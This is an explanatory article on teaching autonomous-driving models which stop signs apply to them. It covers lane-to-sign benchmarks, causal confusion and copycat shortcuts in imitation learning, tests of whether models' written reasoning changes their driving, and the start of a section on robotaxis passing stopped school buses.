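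The published rates imply that only 33% to 40% of the signs were relevant, so a program that called every sign irrelevant would have been right at least 60% of the time. An accuracy of 76% is only a modest improvement on that. Finding the signs was much easier than judging whether they were relevant. Across 221,068 recorded sequences, the full system missed 0.49% of the signs, while the position check wrongly dismissed 11% of the relevant ones.

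These figures cover all types of sign, and the later checks may correct some of the errors. For example, a stop sign at the mouth of a side road often stands within 5 metres of the main road, so it could pass the distance test. The direction it faces is a better clue.

### Linking each sign to a lane

Karpathy's left-turn sign faced drivers in both lanes, so a system can't use distance and direction alone to determine whether the sign applies. It has to link the sign to the lanes the sign governs.

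OpenLane-V2, the standard benchmark for this task, represents the links as a table with a row for each lane and a column for each sign or traffic light. An entry is 1 if the sign or light governs the lane and 0 otherwise. For Karpathy's sign, the left-turn lane would have a 1 and the main lane a 0. According to *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026), the benchmark contains two sets of 1,000 labelled scenes. It scores lane-to-sign links and lane-to-lane links separately.

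Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested whether this information improves a planner. Their software predicts the table, identifies the car's lane, and keeps only the signs and lights that govern that lane. It then generates a sentence stating, for example, that a green light and a no-right-turn sign control the car's lane. A language model converts the sentence into numbers the planner can use.

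The researchers tried this on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives in which 59.1% of the training scenes contain a sign or light. VAD, an established planner, had an average error of 0.72 metres compared with the human driver's path. Training it to detect signs and lights reduced the error to 0.63 metres, and adding the lane links reduced it to 0.60. Detection alone lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.17%, and adding the links did not lower it further.

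Lane links therefore added little to the average. But as in the example of 10,000 clips, a large improvement in rare scenes, such as junctions with a misleading sign, may barely change the average.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut in OpenLane-V2, a benchmark that records which lanes connect across a junction. As they describe in *Is Endpoint Matching All You Need for Lane Topology Reasoning?*, its labels include lines drawn through the junction, so connected lanes always touch. A rule that links any two lanes whose ends are within 3 metres of each other achieved 92.8% to 96.5% of the best score possible with the lanes that existing models had detected. Learned models did about as well as the rule.

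When the researchers removed the lines inside junctions and asked directly which exits a lane could reach, the simple rule scored only 0.3% to 0.4% of the maximum. To work out which lanes a sign governs, a model needs to know which lanes enter the junction from the same side and where each one leads. Kim and colleagues built a model that groups lanes this way, so that all the lanes facing a traffic light get the same link to it.

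Other datasets test the link between signs and lanes more directly. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes, a dataset whose maps assign every sign and traffic light to the lanes it governs. The MapDR benchmark has 11,060 training samples and 1,076 validation samples. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) gives a scoring rule for MapDR that penalises both missing and extra links. If a sign governs two lanes and a model links it to those two and one other, the model scores two out of three, or 67%.

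Nakka and Nakka (2026), in *From Steering to Pedalling*, photographed streets in Munich from a bicycle and put 2,009 multiple-choice questions to more than 31 models trained on images and text. GPT-5.1 chose the right meaning for a sign 85.3% of the time, but scored 59.9% when it had to use a sign to pick out the lane meant for cyclists. Random guessing on the lane task would score 36.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on sign meaning and 72.6% on picking out the lane.

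Both models did better when the researchers marked a lane and asked whether a cyclist could proceed in it. Gemini scored 90.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 86.2%, while random guessing would score 51.2%. Several models built for driving did worse than general ones. The two leading models date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher. The gap between reading a sign and finding its lane is still informative, because the same models were tested on the same kind of street.

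These question-and-answer scores don't measure what a car would do. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests whether planners obey signs in a closed loop, where the planner's actions change what happens next. The researchers placed signs on 26,020 road layouts taken from real maps of Moscow. They used real layouts because a planner might do well on artificial ones by learning patterns in how a program generates them instead of reading the signs. Training on artificial scenes carries the same risk.

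### Training on signs that face the other road

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, taught two existing models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, to stop at junctions using scenes where the stop sign applied and scenes where it did not. Both are vision-language-action models, meaning vision-language models adapted to output driving actions. AutoVLA uses three forward-facing cameras, and ReCogDrive uses one.

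The researchers started with nuScenes recordings of junctions without traffic lights. They rebuilt each junction in three dimensions using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured shapes. A computer can then draw the scene from camera positions the original car never occupied, and the researchers can add objects to it.

In each scene, stop signs governed one of the two roads and traffic on the other had the right of way. When the car was on the road with the stop sign, it had to stop before the line, let cross traffic pass and then continue. In the control scenes, the sign and line were on the cross street, and the car was supposed to keep driving. In some control scenes, a vehicle was waiting at that sign, so the model could not learn to stop whenever another vehicle was present.

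If a recording had a usable stop sign, the team kept it. Otherwise they inserted a digital sign at the roadside position most visible to the approaching car. They used the painted stop line if there was one, or else the near edge of a crosswalk. If the junction had neither, they added a line.

A program called the rule-based expert then drove through the scenes to show the correct behaviour. Where the sign applied, it usually braked at 2.5 m/s² and aimed to stop with its front bumper half a metre before the line. If there was no cross traffic, it waited two seconds. Otherwise it waited until the last crossing vehicle was 2 metres past the point where their paths met, then another 0.8 seconds. In the control scenes, it followed the path of the original human driver and did not brake for the sign. The models learned to reproduce these paths from the rendered camera images, so this was still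 imitation learning, but with an expert that followed known rules.

The researchers generated 250 events for the first round of training and 200 for each of the next three. After each round, they tested the model on a separate set of eight junctions and recorded how often it failed in each type of scene. They used the failure rates to decide what to generate next. If *m* is the failure rate for one type of scene, that type's share of the new data is

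share = max(*m*, *ε*) / sum of max(*m*, *ε*) over all types,

where *ε* is a small minimum that keeps every type in the mix. Suppose a model fails in 90% of scenes with an applicable sign and no cross traffic, and in 30% of each of four types with cross traffic. The first type would get 0.9/2.1, or 43%, of the new scenes with applicable signs, and each of the others would get 14%.

Whatever the result of this calculation, about two thirds of the new events had an applicable sign and the rest were controls. Without this fixed split, a model that rarely stopped would have received mostly scenes that called for stopping, which could have taught it to stop too often. The researchers also made half of the training samples ordinary recorded driving so that the models would not forget their existing skills.

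### More stops without more unnecessary braking

Before this training, both models hardly ever stopped, so neither showed the habit of stopping for every sign. After four rounds, both stopped much more often where the sign applied, and neither braked more in the controls.

| Model | Stops before the line when the sign applies | Unnecessary braking when the sign is on the cross street | Yielding to cross traffic |
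|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA before training | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA after four rounds | 0.897 | 0.036 | 0.984 |
| ReCogDrive before training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.588 |
| ReCogDrive after four rounds | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.592 |

The first two columns need to be read together. The original ReCogDrive had a perfect score for avoiding unnecessary braking because it drove past every sign, whether or not the sign applied. The trained version kept that score while stopping in two thirds of the cases that required a stop.

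A successful stop had to last at least a second. The front bumper could cross the line by no more than 0.3 metres, and the car could not stop more than 5 metres before the expert's position. The test for unnecessary braking was more lenient, so a car could slow slightly for a sign on the cross street and still pass. A plan counted as unnecessary braking if it covered less than 70% of the distance the car would travel in three seconds at its current speed (24 metres at 8 metres per second), or if its average speed in any one-second period fell below 60% of the current speed.

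ReCogDrive also learned to stop without learning to yield. When the car was already stopped at the line, about 41% of its plans moved the car forward more than a metre before the last crossing vehicle had passed. None of the plans led to a collision in the test, but the rule requires drivers to yield as well as stop.

It is less certain that the models learned what the sign meant. The tests were open-loop, meaning that the expert drove while the researchers scored the models' plans at fixed moments. The main score is taken 1.5 seconds before the expert stops. At its usual braking rate, the expert is then moving at 3.75 metres per second (about 8 mph) and is 2.8 metres from its stopping point.

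Both models receive the car's speed and acceleration as inputs, so a model could score well by completing a stop that the expert had already begun. A model that only continued the car's current motion would also pass the control test, which uses only moments when the expert is not slowing down. The original models had the same inputs and seldom stopped, but training could have taught them this shortcut in addition to, or instead of, responding to the sign. To rule this out, the researchers would need to let each model approach a sign at normal speed and control the braking itself.

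Luo and colleagues also built the controls and the main scenes from different junctions, so the sign was not the only difference between them. A model might have told them apart by a stop line across its own lane or by some other feature of the road. Relying on the stop line would often be sensible, but it would not help at a junction with worn paint. A stricter control would use the same junction twice and change only which road had to stop.

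### What happened without the controls

The same paper directly tests how much controls matter, but for a different task, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The control has the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian, so the two scenes are identical until the pedestrian appears. In both scenes, the expert slows to 4 metres per second before reaching the vehicle, then brakes further only if a pedestrian steps out.

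The researchers trained ReCogDrive with and without the control scenes, keeping everything else the same. Without them, the model avoided more collisions by slowing down almost everywhere. Its collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224. On average, its plans covered only about a fifth of the distance that the expert drove when there was no pedestrian.

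The researchers also compared the model's plans in each pair of scenes at the moment the pedestrian appeared, and counted how often the plan was more than a metre shorter in the scene with the pedestrian. This happened in 16.5% of pairs after training with controls and in 3.5% after training without them. Training with controls made the model respond to the pedestrian more often, but it still usually planned to drive about as far whether or not the pedestrian was there.

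The rate of unnecessary braking was a poor indicator of the problem. It rose from 0.003 to 0.050, still well under the researchers' limit of 0.10 for accepting a model. On this task, it measured only whether the plan was more than 1 metre per second slower than the expert's during the first half-second, so a plan that slowed down later could pass. The progress score revealed the problem because it covered the whole plan, but the paper reports no such score for the stop-sign task.

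A third model, LAW, is an even clearer example. Before any extra training, it had a collision-free rate of 0.967, higher than either of the other models achieved with controls, so a test with pedestrians alone would have ranked it first. But it braked unnecessarily at every moment tested in the control scenes and made only 11% of the expert's progress.

The researchers removed the controls only in the pedestrian task. A model trained without cross-street signs would plausibly learn to stop for any sign it can detect, but the experiment does not establish this. The pedestrian controls were also more closely matched than the stop-sign controls, so the effect may differ in size for stop signs.

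The pedestrian task does give some support for focusing new data on failures. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate reached 0.751 when the researchers updated each difficulty level's share of the data after every round, compared with 0.691 when all levels got equal shares.

### Ten approaches at two junctions

The stop-sign results come from a very small test. The models trained on 43 junctions, but the final test had only two junctions where the sign applied to the car and five where it applied to the cross street. The researchers generated 248 events from these seven junctions. Many were variations on the same approach, so for the main score they averaged the results over ten independent approaches.

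AutoVLA's score of 0.897 therefore equals about nine successes in ten. If the approaches were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to more than 99%. The real uncertainty is greater because all ten approaches were at the same two junctions. ReCogDrive's score also fluctuated, falling from 0.659 to 0.457 in the third round before rising to 0.667 in the fourth.

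How well a model learned to stop also depended on its earlier training. When the researchers started from versions already trained on the pedestrian task, AutoVLA reached only 0.599 and ReCogDrive 0.358. Both kept most of their earlier skill. AutoVLA's collision-free rate fell from 0.579 to 0.569, and ReCogDrive's fell from 0.765 to 0.733.

The pedestrian task is another reason to be cautious about open-loop scores. After training, AutoVLA's open-loop collision-free rate rose from 0.261 to 0.579. But when the same trained model drove in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before training. The researchers then trained it further by letting it drive while the expert supplied the right plan from wherever the car ended up, which reduced the collision rate to 12.3%. They did not do this for stop signs.

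They tested ReCogDrive in a real van, again only on the pedestrian task. In an empty car park with a dummy on a wheeled board, the original model passed safely in one of five trials and the version with open-loop training in four of five. If the training had made no difference, a result at least that favourable would occur about 10% of the time.

The stop-sign scenes were also easier than Karpathy's examples in two ways. The researchers kept a scene with an applicable sign only if a forward-facing camera could reliably detect the sign, which excluded signs hidden by leaves. The misleading signs in the controls were all ordinary signs for the cross street, so the models did not have to deal with pictures of signs, signs on clothing or signs on trucks.

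All the junctions were on urban streets, and there were no freeway scenes. The expert began limiting its speed for the sign within 30 metres of the line. Braking at 2.5 m/s², it could stop in that distance from at most 12 metres per second, or about 27 mph. From 65 mph it would need 168 metres. A freeway version would need different training scenes, including some where a truck carrying a stop sign stays ahead of the car for minutes. The car should keep driving in those scenes, but a model that had learned to associate stop signs with junctions might do so without learning that the sign on the truck doesn't apply to it.

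## Driving models that learn the wrong cause

Luo and colleagues' models may have scored well partly by continuing stops that the expert had already begun, which would be a form of causal confusion. Researchers have been trying to remove such shortcuts for years and still disagree about what causes them.

### A brake light on the dashboard

The best-known example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Suppose a developer trains two identical networks on the same recordings of a human driver. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The developer covers the dashboard in the second network's images. Both networks predict the driver's braking well on recordings, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on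 only after someone brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking.

This was an illustration, not an experiment. The researchers did not build either car, but they did draw a causal diagram of the problem. In simplified form, it has two chains:

- pedestrian ahead → driver brakes → brake light comes on a moment later
- pedestrian ahead → pedestrian still ahead a moment later → driver keeps braking

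In the recordings, the light and the continued braking coincide because both follow from the earlier situation and the driver's earlier action, not because the light causes the driver to brake. When the network drives, its own output controls the light, so the light no longer carries any information about the pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues express the difference in the notation of causal inference. A network trained on recordings estimates p(*A* | *X*), the probability of the expert's action *A* given an observed situation *X*. A network that must handle new situations needs p(*A* | do(*X*)), where "do" means someone has set *X* by hand. Switching the brake light on by hand would show that the light does not make the driver brake.

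### Why more information made driving worse

De Haan and colleagues ran their actual experiments on five simple simulated tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a hill; Hopper, which has a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, they added the expert's previous action to the network's input, which in the games meant showing a small symbol on the screen. The other version left this information out.

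All the networks predicted the expert's actions on new recordings almost perfectly. The scores of networks without the extra information approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while networks with it either needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's actions on new recordings better but scored worse when it played.

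Including the previous action as an input made driving worse because the model could reduce its training error by copying that action. Suppose a recording has ten samples a second and the driver changes action six times in a minute. Copying the previous action is right for 594 of the 600 samples, or 99%. But a car that only copies its previous action never changes what it is doing, so it repeats any mistake it makes.

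The paper's closest evidence from driving is an experiment that another team, led by Dequan Wang, ran in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The team compared two networks that were identical except that one received the car's past path. The network with the history predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain, but the shorter distance and higher number of interventions also suggest that the network with the history drove worse.

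De Haan and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs by switching off a random selection at each step. Then they let the network act with different subsets and kept the inputs that led to high scores. On MountainCar and Hopper, this found the true causes in tens of trial runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol.

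A set of *n* inputs has 2*ⁿ* subsets, or about a billion for the 30 inputs the researchers used in Pong. They made the search manageable by estimating the value of each input separately. The method also needs inputs that each describe a single feature of the scene, and either trial runs or an expert who can answer questions. Trial runs on real roads would be dangerous with most subsets.

The method suits a brake light better than a stop sign. A developer can remove the light from the input because it is never a reason to brake. Stop signs often do require braking, and a car that ignored all of them would be far more dangerous than one that stopped for too many. The model has to use the sign in some scenes and not in others, but the method can only keep or drop an input for all scenes.

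### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 paper by Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, reported causal confusion in more realistic conditions. The researchers trained a network to drive in CARLA, an open-source city driving simulator, from a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction such as "turn left". Some of the cars stopped and never set off again, which the researchers called the inertia problem.

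In driving recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped in the next frame. Suppose a recording at ten frames a second shows a car waiting at a red light for 30 seconds, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last three frames before the car moves. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in 297 of those 300 frames. A car that follows this rule will not leave when the light turns green, and because its speed remains zero, the rule continues to apply.

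The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. They counted an inertia failure when a car ran out of time after standing still for at least eight seconds without using the accelerator. These failures became more common with more training data, and in most conditions the networks trained on 10 hours drove best. All the data came from one town with 2.9 km of road, so the additional hours probably contained many more examples of waiting but few new situations.

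Codevilla and colleagues partly remedied this by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as control the car, though some cars still got stuck. To estimate speed, the image-processing part of the network has to pick up visual clues such as free space ahead and the state of traffic lights, which makes the control output less dependent on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the share of completed trips rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but barely changed in moderate traffic (54% to 56%).

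*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the more general tendency to repeat the last action, known as the copycat problem. The problem can arise even when the previous action is not an input, because a few successive images show how the car has been moving. Because the method is designed for one misleading cue, the previous action, it needs neither the search through possible causes that de Haan and colleagues used nor trial runs during training.

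Both problems could make a car mishandle a stop sign that does apply. A copycat model might drive through because it was already moving, and a model with the inertia problem might stop correctly and then stay stopped. The second failure would look like the planner flaw that left a simulated car waiting for a parked bicycle, although that flaw came from a hand-written rule rather than from training data.

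### Removing the stop sign from the scene

Bansal and colleagues had anticipated the copycat problem in 2018, when they built ChauffeurNet. Their network received the car's positions over the previous eight seconds. They warned that it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if those positions showed the car already slowing, in which case it would never stop when it drove by itself.

To prevent this, they deleted the past positions from half of the training examples, leaving only the current one, so the network had to use other information. They did this for every model they compared, including the purely imitative one, so their results do not show how much it helped. De Haan and colleagues later tried a similar technique on their own tasks. It improved performance on MountainCar and Hopper, though less than their own method did, and on only one of the three Atari games.

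Bansal and colleagues applied the "do" operation directly when they removed the stop signs from 20 simulated scenes, because they set the suspected cause by hand. If the model had stopped only because it was already slowing, removing the sign would have made no difference. They also ran 20 scenes with and without other vehicles, and the model again behaved correctly every time.

Even after twenty successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The stop-sign test also had no paired control, so it could not show whether the model took context into account.

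Removing a sign was easy because ChauffeurNet's input was a drawing of the scene. To test a camera-based model this way, a tester has to edit the images convincingly or rebuild the scene, as Luo and colleagues did with Gaussian splatting.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) rejected the explanation that these models learn the wrong cause. Several of them worked at Aurora, the driverless-truck company. They argued that the failures are a case of distribution shift, made worse by feedback from the model's own actions. If a car brakes by mistake, the model's next input shows that the car has been braking. A model that relies on this input brakes again, and each repetition takes the car further from anything the expert did.

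They mainly object to the word "confounder", which in statistics usually means a hidden common cause that distorts the relationship between two things. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the recordings contained both the earlier situation and the earlier action, so nothing was hidden. With unlimited recordings that covered every situation, a sufficiently flexible network would learn the right rule, because some recordings would show the brake light without the pedestrian or the pedestrian without the brake light. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a model.

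Spencer and colleagues use a standard result to show how feedback multiplies errors. Suppose a model has a chance *ε* of making a mistake at any one step of a recording, and then drives for *T* steps. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *T*²*ε*, because a mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which the model makes more. If an expert also labels the situations the model reaches, the number grows only in proportion to *Tε*. For a minute of driving at ten steps a second with *ε* = 0.001, these limits are 360 and 0.6 mistakes.

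In an intermediate case, the expert occasionally visits every situation the model will reach. If the model reaches each one at most *C* times as often as the expert did, plain imitation has a limit of *TCε* mistakes, or six in the same minute when *C* = 10. The researchers recommend a different remedy for each case.

| Situation | Recommended remedy |
|---|---|
| The model is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly | Collect more recordings |
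| It is not, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the model will reach | Use a simulator to find where the model goes, and adjust training on the existing recordings to match |
| It is not, and the model reaches situations the expert never visits | Ask an expert what to do in those situations |

De Haan and colleagues propose instead to identify the inputs that cause the expert's actions and make the model ignore the others. Their method can also involve questioning an expert, but it needs far fewer answers. On Hopper, the standard method, which asks an expert about each situation the model reaches, needed tens of thousands of answers to match their result.

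Spencer and colleagues' argument for collecting more data depends on recordings that cover every situation, and 100 hours in one small town do not. Codevilla and colleagues' finding that more data made the inertia problem worse therefore does not refute it. A developer who follows Spencer and colleagues' advice needs more varied data, not just more hours.

They also concede that if the expert acts on something the recordings do not contain, the problem really is causal and would persist even with unlimited data. This could easily happen in driving, for example when a human driver slows down because of a siren but the recordings contain only camera images.

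*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested this situation with simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze in a wind that the learner could not observe. The wind affected both the learner's compass reading and the difficulty of reaching the goal. During training, the compass reading was correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changed, a learner that relied on the compass steered the robot into walls.

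Methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded. Plain imitation with the compass removed reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze. This fell to 71.2% in a large maze and to 30.8% for a humanoid robot on a longer task, because small errors accumulated until the robot reached places the expert had never been. The proposed methods, which removed the misleading input and also let the robot practise, averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate.

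Both diagnoses were therefore partly right in this experiment. Removing the false cue was necessary, but the robot also needed training that dealt with its own mistakes. Tagor and colleagues chose which inputs to remove by using a diagram of what causes what. Such a diagram is simple to draw for a robot, a compass and the wind, but would be much harder for a city street.

### Shortcuts that fit the data exactly

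In most of these cases, the shortcut is slightly less accurate than the right rule, so suitable data can expose it. But Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a shortcut in robot arm control that solves the training task exactly. A large base model controls the arm, a human operator takes over when it goes wrong, and a small correction module learns from those takeovers.

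Let *b* be the action the base model proposes, *h* the action the operator takes, and *d* the module's correction. The correct value of *d* is *h* − *b*, so the module's training error is

*d* − (*h* − *b*) = (*b* + *d*) − *h*.

The right-hand side is also the error of a model that copies the operator's whole action without using the base model. If the module receives *b* as an input, it can cancel *b* and output its own guess at the full action. The two tasks then have the same solutions, whatever the data. The small module then has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers, in situations where the much larger base model failed.

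Guo and colleagues solved this by not giving the module the base model's action. In a real-world test of plugging a connector into a socket, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3% after two hours of human data. Their theorem shows that more takeovers cannot make the two tasks different, but it does not show that the module must fail. With enough data, copying the operator's whole action might also work well.

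The researchers contrast their case with the inertia and copycat problems, in which the shortcut only predicts the answer well. Their theorem is not about driving, but the same problem would arise if a company used safety drivers' takeovers to train a small module to correct its planner, and gave that module the planner's output.

A stop-sign dataset can have a similar flaw. If every visible sign in the recordings applies to the car, the rule "stop whenever a sign is visible" fits the data perfectly. Adding more clips of the same kind wouldn't change that, but here a different kind of clip would help, such as the cross-street controls that Luo and colleagues used.

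### Showing a model where to look

Another approach is to tell the network which parts of the image matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while playing Atari games or driving in CARLA. They turned each person's gaze into a map that was bright where the person had looked. During training, they penalised the network when its internal activity did not match the map, but the trained network runs without an eye tracker.

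The researchers tested the method on 15 Atari games, with and without a misleading symbol that showed the previous action. Using gaze improved the average score over plain imitation by 13.0% in the normal games and by 27.1% in those with the symbol, where there was a false cue to avoid. In two of the games, the method still worked reasonably well when only 20% of the data included gaze.

The driving results were more modest. With 71 minutes of demonstrations, the method improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. The 76% figure for CARLA in the paper's abstract is how much larger the method's gain was than that of the next best method, which implies that the next best method gained nearly 5%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method does not address the copycat problem, because a gaze map shows which part of the image matters but not whether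 the model is relying on the past.

Recording gaze is expensive, so Gong, Bahrani and colleagues generated the maps automatically in *AutoFocus-IL* (2025). They gave a vision-language model sample frames from each drive and prompted it to describe the task and list the objects that might matter. A detector then tracked those objects, and the vision-language model selected those that mattered for the expert's action at that point. For example, it could keep a pedestrian on the road and drop one on the pavement. Training penalised the driving network for activity elsewhere in the image.

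The researchers also created confounded scenes similar to the 2019 brake-light example. They drew a red circle at the top of the image to represent a brake light, and arrows to show the previous moment's steering and throttle. Their main result in CARLA is a 104% improvement over plain imitation, but this figure combines scenes with and without these icons. They also report better results than methods that use human gaze. Each method had 20 test drives on familiar routes and 20 on unfamiliar ones, which is a small number for comparing similar methods.

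Attention maps work best when the true and false causes are in different parts of the image, like a pedestrian and a dashboard light. With a misleading stop sign, the network may attend to the right place and still respond wrongly. The method of Gong and colleagues could help a little more than gaze, because the vision-language model is given the expert's actions. If the expert drove past a sign on a truck, the model might leave the sign off the map, and training would then discourage a response to it. The tests on confounded scenes used icons rather than signs that did not apply.

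Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, attribute the problem to the expert driver's recorded path rather than the model's inputs. Human drivers wander slightly within their lane for reasons that nobody can infer from the recording, and a network may associate these movements with irrelevant features of the scene. The researchers replaced points on the recorded path with nearby points on the centre line of the lane, and penalised paths that overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users.

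The resulting model completed 48.64% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop tests in CARLA, and had a driving score of 78.08. The same network trained only by imitation did considerably worse. But a lane's centre line shows where to drive, not when to stop, so this change would do little to help the model handle stop signs.

### Whether stated reasons match the driving

Vision-language-action models seem to offer a simpler check, because many of them can explain their actions in words. If a model explained that a stop sign faced the cross street and then drove on, an engineer could see that it had used the context, provided the explanation was connected to how the model chose its action.

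In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. They sorted the objects in recorded street scenes into three groups. An object is active if the car would have moved differently without it, like a green light the car is obeying. It is dormant if it could become active within half a second, like a pedestrian standing beside a crosswalk. Everything else, such as a car parked on the shoulder, is a distractor. A stop sign that faces only the cross street would presumably be a distractor too.

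The researchers used these labels to produce 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Random answers would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%, and four driving models scored below 40%. These below-chance scores may partly reflect badly formatted answers, because the researchers marked an answer as wrong if their software could not read it.

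On average, the driving models scored 6.8 percentage points lower on questions about distractors than on questions about active objects, while the general-purpose models scored 6.5 points higher on distractors. Training a model to drive may therefore make it more likely to treat a visible but irrelevant object as a cause. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points lower than the general model it was built on, while Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points lower than its base model. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards used in training. Scores fell least where the reward graded answers separately from driving.

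Models that answered the questions well did not predict the car's path any better. Across the 13 models, the correlation between question score and path error was −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, at 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether any one model uses its own reasoning.

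Two other tests address that more directly. In one, the researchers described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and compared each model's new path with a reference path for the altered scene. UniDrive-VLA's average error rose from 0.68 to 2.90 metres. Some models hardly changed their path, some swerved wildly, and others stopped regardless of the change. Only WiseAD adjusted its path in reasonable proportion to the change.

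In the other test, the researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with text that called for different behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same in every version of the test, and OpenREAD's stayed the same whenever it had the camera images. This is the clearest evidence that a model's explanation can have no effect on its driving, but it comes from a single scene.

### When reasoning led to more braking

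Oh and Lee reported almost the opposite result in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026). In their experiments, written reasoning changed the model's decision, but not in a way that depended on the real cause. They studied counterfactual reasoning, in which a model considers what would have happened if a cause had been absent. For example, a model might write that there would have been no crash if the van had not pulled out.

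They trained five small open models on videos of accidents, once with this kind of reasoning and once without. Each model had to choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Reasoning made most of the models more cautious. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which chose to stop in 45.7% of the cases that required it, up from 21.7% without reasoning. But it kept going in only 45.1% of the cases where that was right, down from 59.3%.

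The researchers then showed this model ordinary driving videos without accidents and counted how often it wrongly chose to stop or slow down. They repeated the test after two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Unnecessary braking without counterfactual reasoning | Unnecessary braking with it |
|---|---|---|
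| Examples only | 25.0% | 69.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 21.6% | 67.0% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning (GDPO) | 12.4% | 61.0% |

Oh and Lee removed different things from the videos to test whether decisions depended on the cause of the accident. People changed their decision mainly when the object that caused the accident disappeared. The Qwen model trained on examples with reasoning changed its decision about half the time, whatever they removed: 52.4% of cases for the object that caused the accident, 54.6% for an irrelevant object, and 51.9% for a blanked-out piece of background.

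The reason for the model's extra caution remains unclear. Words about danger do not seem to explain it, because when the researchers added text to the ordinary videos, the model braked slightly more often after neutral text (78.8%) than after text about hazards (72.3%). The models had between one and seven billion parameters, so larger or more specialised driving models may behave differently.

### Evidence that reasoning helps

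Oh and Lee acknowledge that earlier research has repeatedly reported better driving from models that reason in words, including in closed-loop tests. One system they cite, Alpamayo-R1, explains each decision as a chain of causes. These gains are the best evidence for written reasoning because they are in driving itself rather than in answering questions.

Oh and Lee suspect that some of the gains come from how the tests work. On a separate set of ordinary drives, they looked at scenes where the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways. A model trained with counterfactual reasoning planned such a move in 6.0% of them, compared with 17.9% for a model trained without it. Most of the recorded paths in that set are nearly straight, so a model that seldom turns can have a low average error. This could explain better scores on recorded paths, but it is a weaker explanation for better results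 in closed-loop tests, where a car that fails to turn does not reach its destination.

The paper's results also give some support to reasoning. When the three decisions have equal weight, average accuracy rose by about three percentage points in three of the five models, stayed almost the same in one and fell by about three points in the other. If reasoning had only made the models more cautious, equal losses on the other two decisions would have offset the gains on "stop". The benefit is small and inconsistent, and it hardly justifies a large increase in unnecessary braking, but it suggests that reasoning did more than shift every answer towards "stop".

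Reasoning might also help during training without guiding the car afterwards. A network that has to explain its decisions may learn to represent lanes, signs and pedestrians more accurately, even if its path does not depend on the text it produces. That would reconcile the reported gains with Alpamayo-1.5's unchanged path. But an engineer who read such a model's explanation would learn little about why the car stopped. To find out how common this is, researchers would need to repeat the text-swapping test on many scenes, including some where a stop sign does not apply to the car.

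## Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The stop sign on a school bus is mounted on an arm that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off, and it applies only when the arm is out. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past buses with the arm out, in some cases after first stopping. The Tesla at the billboard made the opposite error by responding to a stop sign that did not apply.

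### When a driver may go again

Most of the documented incidents took place in Texas, where the rule is in the Legislature's *Transportation Code*. It refers to the bus's "visual signal", which in these incidents meant the flashing red lights and the stop arm.

| | Stop sign at a junction | Stopped school bus in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Fixed, so a map can include it | Wherever the bus stops |
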